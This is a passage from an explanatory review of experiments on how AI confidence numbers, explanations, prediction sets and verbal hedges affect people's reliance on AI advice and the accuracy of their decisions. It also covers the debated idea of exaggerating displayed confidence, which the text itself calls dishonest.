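*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment on the effect of the AI's confidence number itself. In it, 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, guessed whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person's profile listed eight facts, such as age, occupation and marital status. Beside each fact, the workers saw how many in ten people with that characteristic earned more than $50,000.

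After 20 practice profiles, each worker judged 40 more. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw information from the AI, and chose between their answer and the AI's. They then learned which answer was right. They earned five cents for a correct final answer and lost two for a wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues varied three things, which made eight groups of nine people:

- Half the workers saw the AI's confidence, as a statement that the model was right so many times out of ten on similar people.
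- Half saw the AI's answer. The rest had to decide whether to delegate without seeing it.
- Half had an AI that used all eight facts. The rest had one that ignored marital status, and they knew this.

The AI's confidence always lay between 50% and 100%. The researchers divided this range into five equal bands and drew eight of each worker's profiles from each band, so workers saw many more low-confidence cases than they would have in a random sample. As a result, the AI was right on 75% of the profiles, compared with about 84% on a random test set. The workers' own answers were right 65% of the time.

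Workers who weren't shown the AI's confidence switched at about the same rate whatever it was. Those who were shown it switched much more often when it was above 80%, and slightly less often when it was below 60%. The workers who delegated blind showed the same pattern. Leaving marital status out of the model made no significant difference to how much workers relied on the AI, which was reasonable because the model was only one point less accurate without it.

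Yet the workers' final answers were no more accurate with the number than without it. Profiles that were hard for the AI were hard for the workers too, and the workers were less accurate than the AI in all five bands of confidence. In a yes/no task, exactly one party is right in any disagreement, so the party that is more accurate within a band must also be right in most of the disagreements there. Even when the AI's confidence was low, then, overruling it would not have improved accuracy on average. Someone who went by the number alone could do no better than accept every answer and score 75%.

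Workers rarely disagreed with the AI when it was confident, so seeing a high number could persuade them to give up only a few wrong answers. Suppose the AI was right on 90% of the 16 profiles in the top two confidence bands and a worker was right on 78%. Switching to the AI's answer at every disagreement would gain the worker about two correct answers. If the display raised switching by 30 percentage points, the gain would be about 0.6 of a correct answer, or 1.4 percentage points of accuracy over all 40 profiles. With 36 people on each side of the comparison, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about that size, so the experiment can't rule out a small benefit.

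A follow-up with nine more workers replaced the number with a bar chart of how much each fact had pushed the AI towards its answer. In principle, workers could tell that a prediction was uncertain when the bars nearly cancelled out. The workers switched at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence, as they had when they saw neither the number nor the chart.

The model was simple by today's standards, but the obstacle to better decisions was that the AI was more accurate than the people at every level of confidence. More tasks will be like this as AI systems improve. Zhang and colleagues used a model whose probabilities closely matched its accuracy, so their workers never saw misleading numbers.

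### Confidence with and without explanations

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tabulated earlier experiments on AI explanations and found that in all of them the AI alone had done better than the human and AI together. To leave more room for teamwork, they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for 50 book reviews, and answering 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The workers saw the AI's advice while they were deciding and learned after each question whether they had been right.

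People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than either people alone or the AI alone in all three tasks. On beer reviews, they were 89% accurate, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. Their accuracy was about a fifth higher than that of unaided people on the logic questions, but only 2% higher on book reviews, where the AI was seldom right on the reviews that people found hard.

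Other groups saw the same advice with an explanation. For reviews, the display highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, or a phrase chosen by one of the researchers. For logic questions, it gave a short written argument. None of these explanations improved accuracy significantly over showing confidence alone. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer helped people when the AI was right and harmed them when it was wrong.

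One version, the *adaptive explanation*, also gave reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made people less likely to accept doubtful answers, as Bansal and colleagues had hoped, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. A warning helps a person reject the AI's answer, but to benefit from it, the person must then find the right answer without its help.

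The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer without its confidence, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the number. The mix of reviews suggests that the number could have contributed a lot, because the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was most confident and on 18 of the other 25. If people were 82% accurate on their own in both halves, accepting the AI's answers where it was most confident and ignoring the rest would give 24 + 20.5 right answers out of 50, or 89%. This matches the result for beer reviews, but people were probably less accurate on the reviews where the AI was less confident, and other ways of using the advice could produce the same total.

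### Percentages, frequencies and sets

Bansal and colleagues showed the AI's confidence as a percentage, while Zhang and colleagues showed it as a number of times out of ten. The two formats are mathematically equivalent, but earlier research on health statistics had found that patients, journalists and doctors all misread probabilities, and that frequencies were easier to understand.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared percentages with frequencies in an experiment on skin cancer screening. Members of the public looked at photographs of moles, decided whether each was cancerous, and then saw an AI's answer. One group saw no confidence figure, one saw the AI's raw percentage, one saw a recalibrated percentage, and one saw the recalibrated figure as a frequency. The recalibrated percentage had no significant advantage over the raw one. The frequency helped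 people adjust how much they relied on the AI and made them less inclined to favour advice that agreed with their first answer.

Recalibration alone unsurprisingly made little difference. It reduced the calibration error from 0.11 to 0.06, and a participant who judged only 15 photographs had little chance of noticing that. The AI was wrong on three of the 15, so the evidence on over-reliance comes from only those three. Participants were also more willing to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer, so their response to the AI depended on whether they had first answered "cancer" or "harmless". Because missing a cancer is the worse mistake, a low rate of switching to the AI's answer in a medical task isn't necessarily under-reliance.

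For questions with many possible answers, the display can instead show a *prediction set*, a list of every answer with a high enough probability. Developers usually choose the cutoff by *conformal prediction*. They take past cases with known answers and record the probability that the model gave to the right answer in each. If 90% of those probabilities were at least 8%, the cutoff is 8%, and the display for a new case lists every answer with a probability of 8% or more. If the model gives a lump a 50% chance of being harmless tissue, 30% a cyst and 20% a tumour, the display lists all three. If the probabilities are 94%, 4% and 2%, it lists only harmless tissue. About 90% of the sets will contain the right answer, as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

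A conformal prediction set is a list of possible answers that is short when the AI is sure and longer when it isn't. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a randomised trial that tested whether these sets help people. Participants in three classification tasks received no help, a fixed-length list of the model's most likely answers, or a conformal set. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists. Both displays suggest alternatives, so the difference probably comes from the varying length. People did not always decide faster with a conformal set than without help. No group saw a single answer with a percentage, so the trial doesn't help a developer choose between that display and a conformal set.

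In theory, a set has a disadvantage. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use one is not well defined. With a calibrated probability for each answer, a doctor can weigh the chance of a tumour against the harm of missing it. From a set that contains "cyst" and "tumour", she learns only that both passed the cutoff. The chance of a tumour could be 10% or 60%, and these may call for different treatments. The 90% is also an average across sets, so it doesn't apply to the particular set in front of her. If sets with one answer and sets with several were equally common, the first kind could be right 97% of the time and the second 83%, and the average would still be 90%.

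### What an ideal user would gain

A pair that beats both of its members may still be wasting most of what the AI's advice is worth. To measure this, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare participants with an ideal user. This imaginary person has the same information, knows how often each party is right in each kind of case, and always chooses whichever answer has the higher expected score. Guo and colleagues calculate four scores:

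- The *baseline* is the score of the better party alone.
- The *benchmark* is the ideal user's score.
- The *behavioural score* is what the participants achieved.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI in the same share of disagreements as the participants did, but who picks those disagreements perfectly.

The benchmark minus the baseline is the most that teamwork can add. The gap between the benchmark and the participants' score has two parts. *Reliance loss*, the benchmark minus the mis-reliant benchmark, is the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely overall. *Discrimination loss*, the mis-reliant benchmark minus the participants' score, is the score lost by following it in the wrong cases. "Discrimination" here means the participants' ability to tell cases apart, not a property of the AI's confidence.

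The earlier example of 200 yes/no cases shows how this works. The AI and the human disagree on 34 of the cases where the AI's confidence is 90%, and the AI is right in 27 of those. They disagree on 46 of the cases where it is 60%, and the human is right in 28 of those. They agree on the remaining 120 cases, and both are right in 105 and wrong in 15.

The baseline is 150, the AI's own score. An ideal user who can't see the AI's confidence would match it by following the AI every time, because the AI is right in 45 of the 80 disagreements. The benchmark is 160, because an ideal user who sees the confidence reproduces the routing rule and follows the AI only in the 34 disagreements where its confidence is 90%. Showing the confidence therefore raises an ideal user's score by ten cases, which a researcher can calculate before showing it to anyone.

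A participant who tosses a coin at every disagreement follows the AI about 40 times, close to the ideal user's 34, but scores only 145. The best way to follow the AI in 40 disagreements is to choose all 34 at 90% and six of those at 60%, which scores 158.7 on average. Reliance loss is therefore only 1.3 cases, while discrimination loss is 13.7, so telling this participant to trust the AI a little less would achieve almost nothing.

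Guo and colleagues found much the same when they reanalysed the logic questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The participants had done better than both the AI and unaided people, but had achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. They followed the AI somewhat too often, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this made little difference to their performance. Most of the shortfall came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. Because each written question is different, it is hard to estimate what an ideal user could learn from one. The main figures use a generous estimate, which exaggerates the room for improvement, but the conclusions held with a stricter one.

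In other cases, the main problem can be how much people rely on the AI overall. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment that revealed the AI's advice in stages. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, participants were right only 49.8% of the time, and explanations did not help. If the AI was about as accurate on these questions as before, participants could have scored about 26 percentage points higher by accepting all its answers.

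The benchmark can also identify experiments in which people could add little to the AI's performance. In a 2019 experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people alone were 51% accurate. Guo and colleagues calculated that even an ideal user would barely have improved on the AI. Showing participants the AI's overall accuracy raised their scores, but almost anything that made them defer to the AI more would have done the same.

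Guo and colleagues also used their method to compare sequential designs, in which people answer both before and after seeing the AI's assessment, with concurrent designs, in which they answer only with it in view. They reanalysed an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues on predicting re-arrests. The original analysis had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two designs. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Committing to an answer first seems to improve how often people follow the AI, but not their ability to tell when they should.

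### The average across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions or outcomes, which gave 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the analysis is mostly about display and advice rather than routing.

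To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, the pairs did better than humans alone (0.64) but worse than the better of the human and the AI alone (−0.23), so there was no complementarity. The table gives the results separately for experiments with and without displayed confidence, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

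| AI's confidence | Comparisons | Pair against the better party | Pair against the human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) |
| Not shown | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) |
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |

Neither difference between showing and not showing the AI's confidence was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to confidence displays and more to whether the human or the AI is better at the task and how they divide the work. That advice is stronger than the evidence supports. Compared with the better of the two working alone, the estimated effect of combining them was less negative when people saw the AI's confidence, and the intervals are wide enough that showing it could have a useful benefit or none.

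The comparison is also between different experiments, not between people randomly assigned to see or not see the number in the same experiment. If researchers who display confidence tend to choose tasks on which the human and the AI are evenly matched, both columns would look as they do even if the number had no effect. An AI that is only slightly better than the human can add less to the human's performance, and the pair loses less by not always following it. Bansal and colleagues' experiments, which are among the 106, displayed confidence to every assisted participant and also matched the AI's accuracy to that of people.

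Whether the human or the AI was better alone made a much larger difference. The pair did better than either alone when the human was the better of the two (0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People were 81% accurate at classifying birds alone and 90% with the AI's help. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept all the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

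Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the papers behind this average and found that a typical experiment consisted of one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. People in such an experiment can't learn how often the AI is right when its stated confidence is 80%. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback on outcomes. Relative to the better of the person or the AI alone, the human–AI pair scored 0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 in the others, but the evidence for a difference was weak, and no experiment had randomly assigned feedback. Zhang and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues both gave feedback after every question, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain why accuracy didn't improve in the income experiment.

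The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. By late October 2026 it covered 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than humans alone (0.53) and worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone (−0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. The published results cover explanations and the division of labour but not displayed confidence, so the pooled estimates of the effect of showing a confidence number still come from experiments that are at least three years old.

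## Experiments with misleading confidence numbers and with feedback

The workers in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment saw well calibrated confidence numbers, but users of language models often don't. Several teams have deliberately shown participants misleading numbers to find out how much harm they do and whether people notice.

### Confident errors and hesitant right answers

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle before and after seeing advice from a simulated AI. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on 10 puzzles, which made it more accurate than people in a pilot study, who got about 26% right. Each piece of advice came with an Italian phrase describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident.

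On eight puzzles, the advice was labelled highly confident when it was right and slightly confident when it was wrong. On seven, the labels were reversed, and on the other five, the advice was labelled moderately confident. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 on the seven with reversed labels.

Fregosi and colleagues measured over-reliance and under-reliance with odds ratios, where 1 means that the harmful response was as common as the helpful one. For people who had been right and then saw wrong advice, the ratio was 0.14 when the advice sounded hesitant and 0.46 when it misleadingly sounded sure. For people who had been wrong and then saw right advice, it was 0.54 when the advice sounded sure and 6.29 when it misleadingly sounded hesitant. So most people resisted wrong advice even when it sounded sure, but when right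 advice sounded hesitant, they rejected it far more often than they took it. Rejecting right advice does particular harm on puzzles this hard, because most first answers are wrong.

These results are hard to apply to percentages. The experiment used three verbal labels, so it can't show how differently people respond to 70% and 90%. The researchers also classed each answer as calibrated or miscalibrated by whether it turned out to be right, so they would count confident errors as miscalibrated, though even a perfectly calibrated AI makes some. In effect, they compared labels that always gave high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones with labels that always did the reverse. Those labels differ in discrimination, which recalibration doesn't fix.

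Among wrong answers labelled high or low confidence, the miscalibrated ones are those labelled high. The over-reliance result therefore means that people follow advice labelled high confidence more than advice labelled low confidence. Every participant also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles could explain some of the gap.

### Numbers that are always too high or too low

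Li and colleagues studied a more ordinary kind of miscalibration in their experiments with photographs of cities. In the first, 126 people decided whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time, and people alone about 65%. The AI's average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Participants practised on ten photographs and then judged 30 more, without ever learning the right answers.

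The second experiment had 126 new participants. This time, the researchers told them before the practice photographs whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. During practice, participants also learned whether each of their answers was right, and at the end they learned how accurate they and the AI had been. The 30 main photographs again came without feedback. In the table, the switching figures again cover only cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed, and the gain is the rise in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the advice.

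| AI's average confidence | Switching, no warning | Switching, with warning | Gain, no warning | Gain, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 | 8.0 |

When people were not warned, confidence numbers that were ten points too high or too low reduced the benefit of the advice by more than a third. Users of the overconfident AI switched to its answer on 41% of the photographs it got wrong, compared with 28% for the calibrated AI. Users of the underconfident AI switched to its answer on only 17% of the photographs it got right, compared with 27% for the calibrated AI. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one described its confidence correctly, and most people in both groups thought it was about right.

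With a warning, about three quarters of participants recognised the miscalibration, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. Users of the overconfident AI became warier of all its suggestions, so they accepted fewer of its answers, both wrong and right. They reported less trust in its answers as well as in its confidence, although its accuracy had not changed.

The wording of the warning may have contributed to this. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Ten practice photographs were too few to correct that impression, because an AI that is right 80% of the time will still get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time. Participants knew the direction of the error but not its true size, so they didn't know to subtract ten points from every number.

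### Learning what the number means

In *Learning to Trust*, ZhaoBin Li (not the Jingshu Li of the city experiments) and Steyvers (2026) gave people longer to learn. Each of their 200 participants watched 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. After each one, an AI said which colour had the most dots and gave its confidence to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right, learned the answer immediately, and earned one cent for a correct judgement.

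The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so watching the dots did not help. The AI was right half the time, so always accepting its answers earned no more than guessing. People could do better only by working out what the confidence number meant.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four confidence signals. The table shows the typical confidence number for right and wrong answers under each signal, and how often participants judged the AI correctly at the start and end of the session.

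| Signal | Typical number when AI is right | Typical number when AI is wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with an overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as those with the standard one. Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% at the end, when they also accepted 92% of its right answers. Most of this learning happened after the first ten trials, and Li and colleagues gave participants only ten trials of practice.

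To describe how people learned, Li and Steyvers used a model in which each participant translates the number on the screen into a belief of their own. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the chance that the participant thinks the AI is right, then

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is *baseline trust*, which raises or lowers every belief, and *w* is *confidence sensitivity*, which sets how much a change in the number changes the belief. Someone who takes the number at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. Someone who ignores it has *w* = 0, and someone whose belief falls as the number rises has a negative *w*.

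After each trial, the participant compares the belief with the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both quantities:

new *b* = *b* + α × (*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + β × (*g* − *v*) × log(*c*/(1 − *c*))

The learning rates α and β set the size of the adjustments. Each has one value for when the AI was right and another for when it was wrong. The adjustments are also larger when the outcome is more surprising. This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain conditioning in animals.

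On average, participants began with a trust of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.69. A person with these values believes that the AI is right 65% of the time when it reports 50% confidence, and 89% of the time when it reports 90%. If the AI reports 90% and is wrong, the overconfident group's average learning rates after an error (0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity) lower trust to 0.19 and sensitivity to 0.59. After this one error, the person expects the AI to be right less often at every level of confidence, including 82% of the time when it reports 90% and 55% of the time when it reports 50%.

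Over the 50 trials, average trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 in the overconfident group and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 in the underconfident group. Sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in these two groups and the standard group. A person with the overconfident group's final averages would accept any answer with confidence above about 66%. The best cutoff was between 70% and 80%, so this person would still accept too many answers. The model matched 75% of individual judgements.

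Learning was much less successful with the reversed signal. Li and Steyvers counted participants as non-learners if they got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right. Non-learners made up 44% of the reversed group and less than 15% of each other group. The true share of non-learners may be a little higher, since someone who guesses has about a 13% chance of scoring above 60%.

The non-learners began with the usual belief that a higher number means a better answer and ended with an average sensitivity of 0.01. They had stopped believing the number but never discovered that higher numbers went with worse answers. The learners ended at −2.15, and after an AI error they adjusted their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as the non-learners did.

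The task was easier than ordinary work, partly because the signal was so informative that someone who knew the best cutoff would have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. Li and Steyvers' settings imply that, in the overconfident condition, answers shown at 70% were right about a quarter of the time and answers shown at 80% about 95% of the time, so participants only had to find the step between those levels. Even the standard signal was not strictly calibrated, because answers shown at 60% were right about 96% of the time.

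With a language model, the change from one level to the next is usually far more gradual. If an AI is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, a user needs about 64 of those answers before the 10-point gap is twice its standard error.

Participants also had no evidence of their own about the dots, whereas an insurance clerk has read the policy. This gives her another way to catch the AI's mistakes, but she has to learn how to weigh two sources instead of one. Participants saw the right answer within seconds, while the clerk may not learn that a decision was wrong until a customer complains months later, if she learns at all.

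### When the right answer never arrives

People sometimes fail to notice that an AI is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants saw no confidence numbers, so the experiments test whether people can judge an adviser's reliability at all.

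When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. The researchers chose questions that people find hard. Students got only 47% right in a preliminary test with two options per question, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the chatbot against. People who know a subject well would presumably notice sooner that a chatbot is wrong, but they are less likely to ask for advice.

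### How long a confident error counts against an AI

Feedback can also make people too cautious. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game in which participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence percentage. For each answer, they judged whether it was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement and then saw the outcome. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

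One group saw only ordinary answers, 70% of them right, with confidence that was usually higher when the AI was right. A second group saw five wrong answers in a row at 70 to 100% confidence after the first ten questions. A third saw five right answers at 10 to 40% confidence. Everyone then got 45 ordinary answers.

After the five confident errors, participants bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the first group, and their judgements were right 78% of the time instead of 89%. They earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. The hesitant right answers reduced people's bets less but reduced earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents.

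In a follow-up, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied how many confident errors the AI made. After a single error, the drop in bets was small enough to be due to chance. Among people who had seen five errors, judgment of the AI had recovered by the last 20 questions. They judged it correctly 90% of the time, close to the 92% of those who had seen none, but they still bet less, 5.3 cents compared with 6.8.

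The distrust also spread from one type of question to the other. When the confident errors were confined to either trivia or mathematics questions, participants bet less on both types, but the drop was about half as large for the type without such errors.

It is debatable how much of this caution was a mistake. The participants lost money because the AI went back to normal and stayed there, but they had no way of knowing it would, and seeing five confident errors in a row gave them reason to expect more.

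*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), which did not use such a deliberate run of errors, found that seeing outcomes generally raised people's trust in an accurate AI over time. But after they relied on the AI in a case where it did worse than they would have, they trusted it less and made larger errors on the next case. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the betting game.

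### The case for exaggerated confidence

If people don't take confidence numbers at face value, calibrated numbers may not lead to the best decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, argued that an AI can help people more by overstating its confidence. They used the same four kinds of task as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's analysis: paintings, city photographs, sarcasm and census records. The "AI" was the average answer of an earlier group of people. It was fairly well calibrated, with an error of 0.074, and was right more often than most individuals.

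Vodrahalli and colleagues first recorded several thousand judgements made before and after this advice. People changed their response in only about half the cases. The team then trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice, and another to predict how much they would change their answer. They used these networks to simulate people's responses and searched for the change to the confidence numbers that would make final answers most accurate.

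They limited the search to changes that keep the AI's preferred answer the same. If *A* is the log-odds of that answer, the display uses α*A* + β instead, where α and β are constants found by the search (not the learning rates above). The constant β sets a minimum displayed confidence, which is 73% when β = 1. The search produced a large β, so even answers that the AI rated barely more likely than not appeared with considerable confidence.

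New participants then saw either the original or the exaggerated numbers. Among 50 Americans per task, accuracy improved more with the exaggerated numbers in nearly every task. Among 50 British participants per task, the advantage was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Across both countries, the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant.

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose overconfident AI made people's decisions worse. The most likely explanation is that the AI's advantage over people was larger in Vodrahalli and colleagues' tests. Their AI's advice was 78 to 90% accurate, while unaided people in the earlier data were 64 to 73% accurate, so following the AI more was likely to help, as with the fake hotel reviews. Li and colleagues' AI was only about five points better than its users. Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations fit this explanation,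 since the predicted benefit was 0.7 points for an AI that is 75% accurate and 3.1 points for one that is 85% accurate.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, drew a similar idea from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain risky choices. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. To offset this, Nizri and colleagues adjusted the displayed numbers in the opposite direction, showing an 80% chance of rain as more than 90% and a 20% chance as about 13%.

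In a rain forecasting task and a loan approval task, people's decisions followed these stretched numbers more closely than ordinary calibrated ones. Calibration by itself made almost no difference, and people reported the same level of trust either way. But the measure was the correlation between the numbers and people's decisions, which barely changes when all the numbers are raised or lowered together. The correlation also doesn't show whether the decisions were any better.

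The obvious objection to exaggerated confidence is that it is dishonest. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead people and say the method is not suitable for practical use. Li and colleagues worry that a company could use the same technique to steer customers towards choices that harm them.

Exaggeration can also do unintended harm, because people use a confidence number for more than one decision. Suppose the assistant at the insurance company is 65% sure but the screen shows 85%. The clerk may be more likely to accept a good answer, but she will also skip worthwhile checks that cost between 15% and 35% of what a wrong answer would. Fregosi and colleagues add that exaggeration is riskiest when stakes are high and users can't tell that the confidence is wrong.

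Another objection is that users adapt to exaggerated confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants never learned whether individual answers were right, and the team did not study how behaviour changes with experience. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials. After that adjustment, the exaggeration no longer persuades users, and they will trust an AI with accurate confidence numbers too little when they switch to one. Exaggerating confidence also means that more errors appear with high confidence, and such errors lowered people's bets in Dhuliawala and colleagues' game.

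The best distortion also depends on the purpose. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images showed cancerous white blood cells. Those who practised with an underconfident version of a 94% accurate AI later gave better calibrated judgements on their own, while those who practised with the calibrated version did not improve. The researchers still reject secret distortion. They want users to keep access to the calibrated number, and developers to disclose any altered number and its purpose.

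## Experiments with language models: percentages, words and explanations

In most of the experiments described so far, a classifier computed the confidence number or the researchers scripted it. A language model writes the answer, the reasons and often the statement of confidence, so one mistake can affect all three. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey, notes that models often state answers very confidently even when their accuracy is questionable. If the assistant gives the insurance clerk three fluent paragraphs on why the policy doesn't cover the burst pipe, she will form an idea of how sure it is, even without a percentage.

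### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge an AI's answers from its prose. They compared the model's and participants' estimates of the chance that an answer was right. The model's estimate came from its token probabilities. Trivia questions had no answer letters to compare, so the team asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true". Participants never saw the model's estimate and based theirs on its explanation alone.

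In the first experiment, 122 Americans each rated 40 answers that came with the model's ordinary explanation. The table shows how well each estimate separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

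Readers did only a little better than chance. The models' token probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, partly because of how the team selected them. It picked similar numbers of questions from most levels of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of them and PaLM 2 on 50%. A reader who expected the models to be as accurate as usual would have guessed too high. The selection doesn't explain the low AUROC, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

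A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. They began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and one of these phrases, in about nine words. Readers' confidence rose steeply as the wording became more certain, and also rose with length. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version, so the added length made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

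The instruction to sound unsure changed the reasons as well as the tone, which suggests that a model told to sound doubtful may make up a reason for doubt. One question was about what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

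Steyvers and colleagues had assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence, which let them simulate a model whose wording matched its confidence. They kept a rating only if the reader had seen "not sure" for an answer with low model confidence, "somewhat sure" for one in the middle range, or "sure" for one with high confidence. In the remaining ratings, readers' estimates were better calibrated than in the first experiment and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. No participant had used a system that worked this way throughout, so the simulation can't show whether people would come to trust the wording more with practice.

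On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and these were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence, even though participants' estimates had improved. They agreed with the model in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Like the people who saw Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations, they had been warned about doubtful answers but could seldom find better ones. The clerk could do more with a well-placed "I am not sure" than people answering exam questions outside their field, because she has the policy wording in front of her.

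### Hedges and percentages

Words express probability less precisely than numbers do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews half a century of research in which people assigned widely varying numbers to the same expressions. One synthesis of 20 studies found that different populations agreed on the meanings of most of the 52 expressions it covered, but not on "possible".

Small changes of phrase can also matter more than a writer would expect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different openings, including these:

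| Opening | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
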